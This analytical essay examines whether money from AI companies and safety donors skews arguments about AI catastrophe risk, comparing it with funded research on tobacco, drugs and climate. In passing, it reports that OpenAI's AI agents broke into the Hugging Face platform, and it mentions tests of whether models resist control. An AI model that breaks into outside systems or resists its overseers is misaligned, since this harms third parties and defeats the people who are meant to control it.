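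Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the industry leaders' warning about extinction and praising their voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also says that Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted an imaginary high-speed transport system to derail a real Californian railway.

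The sequence fits his theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. After ChatGPT came out, several of the most respected AI scientists said publicly that they were frightened, which gave politicians a reason to change the subject even if the companies had no strategy. The executives' failure to pause is weak evidence that they were lying, because a company that stops alone loses its place to competitors and the danger remains. People who fear a technology may still race to build it if they expect others to build it anyway, although that expectation is also convenient for someone whose fortune depends on building it.

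JD Vance, the American vice president, made a different version of the charge in February 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that he suggested AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. This doesn't fit Bores's RAISE Act, the law that caused the industry's most expensive political fight. The act covers only companies with more than $100 million in revenue, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow its rules but a small competitor would not.

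If fear of extinction were good for business, the largest technology companies should have been spreading it for years. Most of their leaders did the reverse:

- Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.
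- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has probably gained more from AI than any other, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about it and compared it to a microwave oven.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the most powerful models. Musk, who supported it, was the exception among the heads of the biggest firms.

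This reply works better against the idea of an industry-wide plot than against the charge that a few specialised companies have benefited from fear. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned of extinction, and a young company might attract investors and engineers by claiming that its product could transform or end the world. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival. He did not mention extinction in a September 2024 blog post about AI's future, when OpenAI was much richer.

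He may have cynically used the fear while it helped him and then dropped it, or he may equally have believed it from the start and come under pressure from investors and lawyers as the company grew. Either way, success gave him a reason to sound more reassuring, which is what one would expect if the industry favours doubt.

OpenAI's executives stepped up their public calls for federal safety rules in 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance calls this "lip service" from leaders who have noticed what the public thinks. Public opinion also makes it hard to see warnings of AI catastrophe as clever marketing. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters that day rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

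## Does spending on building AI reverse the imbalance?

Besides pointing to super PACs, people who worry about AI risk can make the broader reply that nearly all the money connected with AI goes to building it. In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety that year. The companies' budgets are nearly 400 times larger, which makes it seem absurd to call the worried side better funded.

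Later revisions have barely changed the ratio. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans that the four companies gave investors, which came to more than $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion to about $170 billion. Microsoft's finance chief blamed the cut on delays in capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and gives a total of up to $828 billion, almost 450 times the philanthropy.

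The four companies spend $730 billion a year, which is slightly more per day than AI safety donors give per year. The middle guess for annual funding of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe is $20 million, which the companies spend in about 15 minutes.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, or 65%. But even if a third of the $730 billion went to other things, the ratio would still be more than 250 to 1.

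### Comparing like with like

The complaint about one-sided funding is about how much people write on each side, and money spent on data centres doesn't pay for written arguments. So although the arithmetic is right, a fairer test compares the same kind of spending on both sides.

| Kind of spending | Building AI or resisting its regulation | AI risk and safety | Who spends more |
|---|---|---|---|
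| Data centres and chips | $720–740bn planned for 2026 | About $50m a year of donated computing power | Builders, by up to 15,000 to 1 |
| Staff | About $1.7bn a year at Anthropic alone | About $350m a year for the whole field | Builders, by at least 5 to 1 |
| Elections, without ordinary lobbying | At least $54m in 2026 | Over $63m in 2026 | Safety side, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Paid media | At least $0.5m, most fees unknown | At least $1m, most grants unpublished | Unknown |
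| Long reports and essays | None identified | $5m–$50m a year | Safety side |

The donated computing power is Nvidia's promise to British researchers, spread over the five years it covers. Safety groups also buy computing power with their grants, so the true ratio in the first row is lower, though still very large.

The staff figures are rough estimates. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Anthropic's staff at 5,300, and the whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Both estimates use Forethought's budget of $317,000 per person, which is surely too low for Anthropic. Not all of Anthropic's employees do research, and some work on safety. But adding Google, OpenAI and Meta would make the gap much wider.

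The election row omits Meta's own super PAC and ordinary lobbying, where companies of this size probably have a large advantage. Anthropic's money also makes up much of the safety side's total. The media row covers only campaigns about AI policy, not advertising for AI products, which must cost far more.

The builders' advantage shrinks from thousands to one at the top of the table to none lower down, and it reverses for long written arguments. The well-known 400-to-1 ratio comes entirely from the first row.

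Someone worried about AI risk could fairly say that the first row is the one that matters, because data centres will determine what happens to the world and reports may not. The combined plan grew by about $90 billion during 2026, while donors were paying for more warnings than ever. That is a good reason not to think of the worried side as powerful, but it doesn't help a reader find the best case against the AI risk argument.

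A thousandth of one percent of the companies' capital spending, or $7.3 million, would pay for 13 long skeptical reports.

### What investors want to hear

One reason the companies don't buy such reports may be that the strongest skeptical writing would hurt them. An AI company would like the public to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep control of AI. But it would not want to tell shareholders their other main claim, that AI will change the economy slowly, while it is spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

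Shareholders are already nervous about spending on AI. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its operations and investments, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year, Chittum reports. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected a large AI data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity", according to Fitzgerald. A company in this position needs people to believe that AI will be very powerful, very soon, and also safe, and few independent skeptics believe all three.

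Most executives avoid discussing catastrophe with investors. Fitzgerald counted each company's mentions of superintelligence in its results and found none at Amazon or Google.

The spending is better evidence for the AI risk argument than against it. Carlsmith gave a probability of 65% to his first premise, that dangerous systems would be affordable to build, and 80% to his second, that there would be strong incentives to build them. Investment of hundreds of billions of dollars a year makes both more likely, though investors may be expecting better office software rather than machines that plan to gain power. Raising both probabilities to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would double his overall estimate from 5% to 10%.

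### Salaries, shares and resignations

Money can also affect an argument when nobody is paid to write it. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI has a reason to conclude that the danger is small, and to keep quiet if they think it is large.

Jacob Coxon spent about three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned their shares. If he had stayed and kept quiet for two more months, he would probably have owned shares worth a lot of money.

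But he kept his OpenAI shares. When the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked why, Coxon said that he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money". Owning the shares evidently didn't convince him that AI was safe, or stop him from saying that it wasn't. He also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about his former colleagues, pay hasn't made them doubt the danger, but it may have made them less willing to leave or speak out. He isn't sure that he should have left, and says he might go back.

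Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the same period. His team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. Both men gave up well-paid jobs to say that AI was dangerous, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. But we can't infer from two resignations among many thousands of employees how many others agree with them. Those who stayed may think the danger is small, believe they can reduce it from inside, or not want to give up the pay.

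Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi reported O'Callahan's resignation, claims that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction. He says they do this mainly through cultural pressure, though staff sometimes also lack permission, especially at Anthropic. As evidence, he cites a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, which were mostly with former employees. He concludes that the companies can't be spreading fear as marketing, since they wouldn't silence the staff most able to spread it.

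The interviews could have other explanations. People who leave are probably more worried than those who stay, and they have more time to talk. A company could also want its chief executive to warn about AI in carefully chosen words without wanting every engineer to do the same. Mowshowitz isn't neutral, since he helps Lightcone Commons decide which AI risk projects to fund. Still, his account fits what former OpenAI staff have said about the company's checks on research papers.

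Pay gives people a reason to agree with their employer, whatever its view, so shares in an AI company don't always push employees towards doubting the risk. Anthropic warns about AI and pays for campaigns to regulate it, so an employee there might find it awkward to say the danger is imaginary.

The leaders of AI companies disagree about the danger. Zuckerberg and Nadella play it down, and their companies account for over $300 billion of this year's capital spending. The leaders who warn of extinction get a great deal of free publicity, and their warnings are more striking because they profit from the technology. Few things a foundation commissions could attract as much attention.

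### Advertising and working products

AI products can also make people more skeptical of AI risk. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may find it hard to imagine the same technology killing everyone, and companies advertise such everyday uses. This could influence far more people than any essay, even if skeptics wrote nothing.

Spending on building AI doesn't seem to have reversed the imbalance so far. Mowshowitz quotes a poll by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another poll found nearly eight in ten Americans in favour of slowing or stopping AI development. The concern isn't very deep, since voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance. Shor's poll also came just after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was in the news. People might be even more worried if they didn't find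 AI so useful.

Money spent on building AI can also help the people who warn about it, because a product's behavior can convince others of the danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians who had ignored MIRI for years wanted to talk to it. Its head, Nate Soares, arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came and asked basic questions, such as how much time was left.

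### AI wealth on both sides

The boom also helps the worried side because many of its donors own parts of AI companies or made their money in the same industry. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Moskovitz and Tallinn among the industry's founders and investors who give money to manage its effects. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, one of the four companies in the 400-to-1 comparison.

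Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates that the stake was worth $500 million in mid-November 2025. He and Cari Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. Their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, but they own no part of OpenAI.

The stake has probably grown a lot. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and the company later went public at $1.5 trillion. If the vehicle kept all its shares, they could now be worth about $2 billion, ignoring dilution. That is more than all AI safety philanthropy expected in 2026.

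One worry about this money is that donors who gain from AI will go easy on the companies. The opposite worry is that they will exaggerate AI's power in order to raise the value of their shares. The grants don't fit the first worry very well. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating the Hugging Face attack.

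The second worry is harder to rule out when the donors' beliefs and Anthropic's interests agree, as they often do on regulation. An outsider who sees a grant for stricter rules can't tell whether the donor made it out of conviction or because of a stake in Anthropic.

In October 2026, Coefficient addressed part of the problem with its policy of donating shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient wants to invest because some important safety work happens at for-profit companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

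The rule is sensible because a charity that hands out mosquito nets has no influence on AI policy. But it applies to future investments, not to the Anthropic stake from 2021. It also doesn't cover personal ties, such as those of Karnofsky, who made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei. The rule doesn't cover wealth that other donors bring to Coefficient either. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organisation "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for new AI wealth. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

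The new wealth could be very large. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reports that the company has also committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the same price. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff could together give about $37 billion a year.

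If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double the field's 2026 funding. If it were divided as the 2025 money was, with under 4% going to arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, those arguments would get about $65 million more every year. Much of the money may go elsewhere, such as to global health or animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. But Anthropic's staff have links to effective altruism. Transformer reports that nearly 30 of them registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. No comparable group of newly rich people seems eager to fund skeptics.

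The OpenAI Foundation has a more awkward conflict, because its wealth depends on a company whose products it might need to criticise. If it paid for a report that convinced governments to stop OpenAI from training new models, it would probably destroy much of its endowment. Its planned grants for biological defence, cyber defence and model safety don't threaten its endowment in this way. Unlike the donors who fear extinction, it would also gain financially from a convincing report that the risk from AI is small, although it doesn't appear to have funded one.

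TNW argues that this dependence is dangerous because a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when they most needed checking. That would be true if struggling companies cut corners on safety. But if prices fell because AI was less capable than investors had hoped, there would be less to check, and the worried side would lose part of its funding as some of the skeptics' predictions came true.

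## What do tobacco, climate and drug research show about funded argument?

Nobody yet knows who is right about AI catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether money has led either side to wrong conclusions. Companies and donors also paid for arguments about smoking, medicines and the climate, but those disputes are easier to study because later evidence answered the main questions well enough for researchers to check what the paid authors wrote.

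### Passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published the best-known comparison in 1998. They collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking damages health and checked which had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 (13%) by authors without ties. Barnes and Bero also rated each article's quality, but neither that rating nor the article's topic, year or peer-review status predicted its conclusion once they allowed for industry ties.

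BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that 94% of reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm, compared with 13% of other reviews. It described authors with ties as "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88 is a ratio of odds, which were about 14 to 1 for authors with ties and about 1 to 6 for the rest. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion, which is still a large difference. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

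The count can't separate selection, where funders choose people who already agree with them, from influence, where funding changes what people argue. Peter Lee, a statistician who advised the tobacco industry, looks more like a case of selection. He had argued for many years that passive smoking was harmless before he set out the case in a 224-page book. That book is the closest tobacco equivalent of the long skeptical report on AI that nobody seems to have funded. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, a review of the book, Law (1993) objected that Lee did not mention his consultancy and ignored respiratory disease in children, one of the two areas where Law considered the evidence conclusive. Law agreed that the risk to any one person was small, and put the lung cancer risk at about that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

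Tobacco companies' own files, which lawsuits later made public, contain clearer evidence of influence. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of a review funded by Philip Morris with the published version. The consultant's first draft concluded that smoke around a baby after birth was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After the company's executives commented on the draft and met him, the published version said that this effect was "less well established". Nobody has this kind of before-and-after evidence for writing about AI risk.

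Companies could also shape a study before it began. R.J. Reynolds started the 16 Cities Study, which compared people's exposure to smoke at home and at work, and kept substantial control of it throughout. The industry had used the study since 1996 to argue that workplace bans were unnecessary because people breathed in less smoke at work than at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006; Richard Barnes is not the Barnes of the 1998 study) examined the company's documents and the data. It found that the study had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low. In a 2007 reply to the study's lead researcher, Barnes and colleagues wrote that a proper analysis of the same data supported bans, because smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers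 and almost eliminate it for most others.

### Drug trials

Drug research offers many more cases, because most published trials state who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

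A Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. A 27% increase means that if 50 in 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 in 100 company trials would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, so part of the bias came from how the results were written up. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

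Checking each trial's methods would not have revealed the problem. Sponsored trials were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments or keeping track of them, and they were better at hiding from doctors and patients who was getting which drug.

Part of the gap could be innocent, because a company may pay for large trials only of drugs that it already has good reason to think will work. The economist Tamar Oostrom avoided this problem by studying antidepressants and antipsychotics, because different sponsors have tested the same pairs of these drugs against each other. A drug looked about a third more effective when its maker paid for the trial than when someone else did. That advantage shrank once companies had to register trials in advance, which suggests that they had been leaving some disappointing trials unpublished.

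Sponsorship had a much smaller effect on drug trials than on the reviews of passive smoking. The two studies measured different things, but a likely reason is that a trial produces numbers that its author has to report, while the author of a review can decide which studies to believe. Long reports on AI risk leave at least as much to the author's judgment as those reviews did. Carlsmith's 5% came from six probabilities that he chose, and someone employed by a different funder could have chosen others without breaking any rule of method.

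### Climate

In a 2014 study, the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change, and found that their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. People still quote that figure as the cost of climate denial. The Guardian reported in its headline that conservative groups spent $1 billion a year to fight action on climate change.

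The Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, correctly pointed out that Brulle had measured income, not spending, and that most of these groups also worked on other subjects. Brulle had said the same. Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Money Behind the Climate Denial Movement* quotes him as saying that "not all of this income was devoted to climate change activities". If the groups had spent a tenth of their income on climate, the total would have been $90 million a year. People make the same mistake of counting all of a group's money toward one subject when they treat all AI safety funding as money for arguments about extinction.

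The Capital Research Center also complained in a letter to The Washington Post that Brulle ignored much larger sums on the other side. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses his figure to show that the skeptics had more money, but it doesn't show that the skeptics were right about the climate.

*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extended the data to 2018. According to CSSN, a network of researchers who study opposition to climate policy, it found that annual funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, averaging $616 million. That average is well below the 2014 figure even though it includes later years with more funding, so the total evidently depends a lot on which organisations and income researchers count. About 74% of the money came from sources that could not be identified.

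Anonymous donors also paid for long texts. Brulle and colleagues describe a 2016 congressional hearing at which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse held up *Why Scientists Disagree About Climate Change*. The Heartland Institute, a central organisation in this movement, had published the book and posted it to thousands of schoolteachers. Whitehouse said it must have cost a lot to print but nobody knew who had paid for it. A grant database would have missed the book, as it would miss a skeptical report on AI that a think tank paid for out of a general donation.

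In 2016, Yale sociologist Justin Farrell tested whether organisations with corporate funding wrote differently from those without it. He used software to analyse more than 40,000 texts from 1993 to 2013 by 164 organisations that doubted climate change, and checked which of them had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. The funded groups were more likely to produce texts that polarised the issue, and they chose different themes from the other groups. This is good evidence that funding and content were linked, but weaker evidence that funding changed the content, since a company would naturally give to groups that already wrote what it liked. Physics World's *Machine learning reveals links between climate misinformation and philanthropy* reports that in Farrell's later work, written publications were more important than conferences and other events in connecting philanthropy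 with climate misinformation.

Exxon's climate forecasts are a rarer kind of evidence because anyone can now check them. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) gathered every available warming projection that the company's scientists had recorded or modelled between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and the projections were at least as good as those of academic and government researchers at the time. The company's money had not corrupted its scientists' forecasts, but in public the company stressed how uncertain climate science was.

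### When the funded side was right

These cases are famous because the doubt that funders paid for turned out to be wrong. Funders have also paid for correct arguments, so listing only cases like these wrongly makes every funder look dishonest.

The American Cancer Society, which raises money to fight cancer, paid for one of the studies that settled whether smoking is harmful. Its researchers Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed almost 188,000 men from 1952 and found much higher death rates among smokers, especially from lung cancer. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent hundreds of millions of dollars on tobacco control from the 1990s onwards. Its fortune came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, which sold nicotine patches. The foundation was right about smoking, even though an opponent could have accused it of profiting from smokers' attempts to quit.

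American foundations also paid heavily for climate advocacy. Nisbet (2018) examined $557 million in grants that 19 of them made between 2011 and 2015, or about $111 million a year. He argues that for decades such foundations had presented climate change mainly as a pollution problem that a price on carbon and a market shift towards renewable energy would solve. They favoured established groups that pursued these policies through negotiation. The foundations were right that the planet was warming, but their money narrowed the range of solutions that well-funded groups argued for, and those solutions were not necessarily the right ones. Most paid writing on AI risk is about policy, so it could have the same weakness even if the danger is real.

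The campaign against ozone-destroying chemicals is the closest of these cases to AI, because it began with a theory about a disaster that nobody had yet observed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroyed ozone. DuPont and other manufacturers replied that this was unproven. Environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had started with money from the Ford Foundation, campaigned for a ban and sued the American government. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a much greater loss than the models had predicted. In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, and the next year DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

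The people who raised the alarm about ozone had, if anything, understated the danger. The case shows that a warning can be correct even when most of the people willing to work on it full time already believe it, though it doesn't show that theoretical warnings are usually right.

Barnes and Bero's method would also find a strong link between funding and conclusions among authors who were right. Those with ties to the American Cancer Society surely concluded nearly every time that smoking was harmful. Readers know that the tobacco consultants were wrong because epidemiologists counted the deaths. Knowing who paid the consultants wouldn't have been enough to show it.

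### How money can choose the researchers

A funder can bias a field without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows this with a medical disaster and then a simulation.

An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed this in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could also kill and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the heartbeat became regular. Their test took days or weeks and cost far less than waiting years to count deaths.

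The drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. With this support, researchers who used the cheaper test published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, until even researchers without industry money were using it. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with the industry. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

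Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which nobody could be dishonest, even unconsciously. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers must decide whether a drug is better than no treatment. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the drug only 45%.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different way of measuring success, so for some of them the drug looks better than it is.
3. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They share the results with their colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs correctly.
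4. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of those who remain. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to train the newcomer.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug's success rate look higher than it really is by more than a set margin.

Suppose four of the twenty researchers use methods that favour the drug, and everyone runs 75 trials. A newcomer then has a 20% chance of learning one of those methods. If the company pays each of the four to run 100 more trials, the chance rises to 37%. Some newcomers then qualify for company money themselves, which raises the chance further for later newcomers.

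In the simulations, even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. If all the researchers used the same method, the company's money had no effect, because the company had no reason to favor any of them. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that rules on which drugs can be sold protect research in a similar way, by limiting the variety of methods a company can choose from.

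Funding research through an independent agency to offset the company's influence can backfire. When the agency in the model gave money to the most productive researchers, it often funded the same people as the company, because company money had made them productive. It did much better if it judged applicants without counting the extra trials the company had funded. A government agency that gave AI risk grants to the most published applicants would similarly tend to fund people whom donors had already supported.

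### How someone can choose the results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents another model, based on the tobacco industry, in which the industry influences what outsiders hear about scientists' work but not the scientists themselves. In December 1953, the heads of the main American tobacco companies agreed to fight science with science. In 1954, the committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

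In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Each scientist runs only a few tests, so by chance some see the new treatment fail more often than it succeeds. A propagandist who wants people to keep using the old treatment passes only those results to policy makers. The policy makers also hear directly from a few scientists. They correctly treat every result as honest and use the right formula to update their beliefs.

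Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each test it 10 times. Each scientist has a 26% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, so on average about five of them will. The table shows what happens to a policy maker who starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that the new treatment is better.

| What the policy maker hears about | Successes | New belief that the treatment is better |
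|---|---|---|
| All 20 scientists | 110 of 200 | 95% |
| Ten typical scientists, plus the propagandist's five results | 55 of 100, plus 17 of 50 | 9% |
| Only the propagandist's five results | 17 of 50 | 1% |

All the results are real, but the policy maker in the second row ends up further from the truth than before. This is one round of the model. Over many rounds, policy makers can become nearly certain of the wrong answer while all the scientists agree on the right one.

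Larger studies make it harder for a propagandist to fool policy makers by sharing misleading results. If each scientist ran 1,000 tests, fewer than one in a thousand would see a misleading result, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Policy makers are also harder to fool when the real difference between the treatments is large or when they listen to more scientists. A larger scientific community doesn't necessarily help, because it also produces more misleading results for the propagandist to choose from.

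The propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the ones that help their case. Running 1,000 tests as a single large study would probably reveal the truth. Running them as 1,000 studies of one test each would produce about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those. But Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the results because of who paid for them.

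A well-meaning journalist can have a similar effect. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result in favour of each treatment in every round. Policy makers still identify the better treatment, because the results in its favour are slightly stronger on average, but they usually do so more slowly than if the journalist had picked results at random. Correcting the imbalance on AI by paying for exactly one report against AI risk for each report that argues for it could cause the same problem, because the reports would be a fair sample only if the evidence were evenly divided.

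### How well do the comparisons fit AI?

Both AI companies and the donors who pay for AI risk work resemble the funders of tobacco, climate and drug research in some ways and differ from them in others.

| | Tobacco companies | Drug companies | AI risk donors | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Mostly no, though some own AI shares | Yes, but their interests conflict |
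| Control over publication | Commented on drafts and ran studies | Often leave their own trials unpublished | Choose whom to fund and sometimes comment on drafts | Review their own staff's papers |
| Independent measurement | Disease and death rates | Trials that count deaths | Only for parts of the argument | Only for parts of the argument |
| Salaried neutral researchers | Many | Many | Few who write at length | Few who write at length |

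The comparison between AI risk donors and tobacco companies is weakest on profit. Tobacco companies stood to lose customers if people believed the evidence, but Moskovitz does not get richer when a report puts the danger at 10% instead of 1%. The strict rules his grantees often ask for might even reduce the value of the Anthropic shares he set aside for charity. This makes deliberate deception unlikely, but it doesn't rule out industrial selection, which depends only on whom a funder chooses to pay. A donor who sincerely fears AI and funds people whose methods produce high estimates could bias the field in the same way a drug company could.

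AI companies have more in common with the tobacco industry, since regulation could cost them a great deal. Their campaigns against it have included paying people to promote favourable articles, which is close to the propagandist's strategy. But they also need investors to believe that the technology is powerful, and the heads of several of them have publicly warned of extinction. Exxon, by contrast, forecast warming accurately in private and emphasised doubt in public. There would be a real parallel if an AI company's internal estimate of the danger were far higher than its public one, but the industry's critics don't seem to have found such a case.

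In the tobacco cases, conclusions changed after a funder objected, and nobody has shown that this happened with AI risk donors. Karnofsky commented on drafts of Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports. But Open Philanthropy also published reviewers who put the risk thousands of times lower than Carlsmith did, and no tobacco company would have done the equivalent. The comparison is unequal, though, because courts forced the tobacco companies to hand over their files and no court has done that to a foundation. Open Philanthropy's successor could allow a similar test by publishing the early drafts with colleagues' comments on them.

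AI companies have more direct control over what their own staff publish. OpenAI's checks on its research papers, as former employees describe them, could have much the same effect as a drug company leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The comparison doesn't apply to outside skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't need a company's permission to publish.

The most important difference is that AI risk is harder to measure independently, which makes it harder to judge than any of the older disputes. A trial that counted deaths ended the use of the heart drugs. Several industry-funded researchers played leading roles in it, so honest people whom a funder had selected could still discover their mistake. No experiment can show whether AI will cause human extinction, but researchers can measure parts of the argument, such as how fast computing power grows, whether models resist control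 in tests, and whether older forecasts came true. These measurements have exposed errors, including Cotra's growth rates, which were too slow, and the superforecasters' odds on a gold medal in mathematics, which were too low. If the field is wrong about Carlsmith's fifth premise, however, that a disaster would grow until nearly all of humanity lost power, it could stay wrong for decades.

The model of selective sharing also fits AI tests badly, because it treats each result as one noisy sample and assumes that only the overall average matters. Safety groups may well publicise the one alarming test in a thousand, and AI companies may prefer to talk about the other 999. But one test is enough to answer some questions. If a single group of agents breaks into Hugging Face, then agents can do that, however many other tests were uneventful. A reader does need to see all the tests to judge how often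 it would happen. The model fits essays even less well, because ten essays that share a premise are not ten independent samples.

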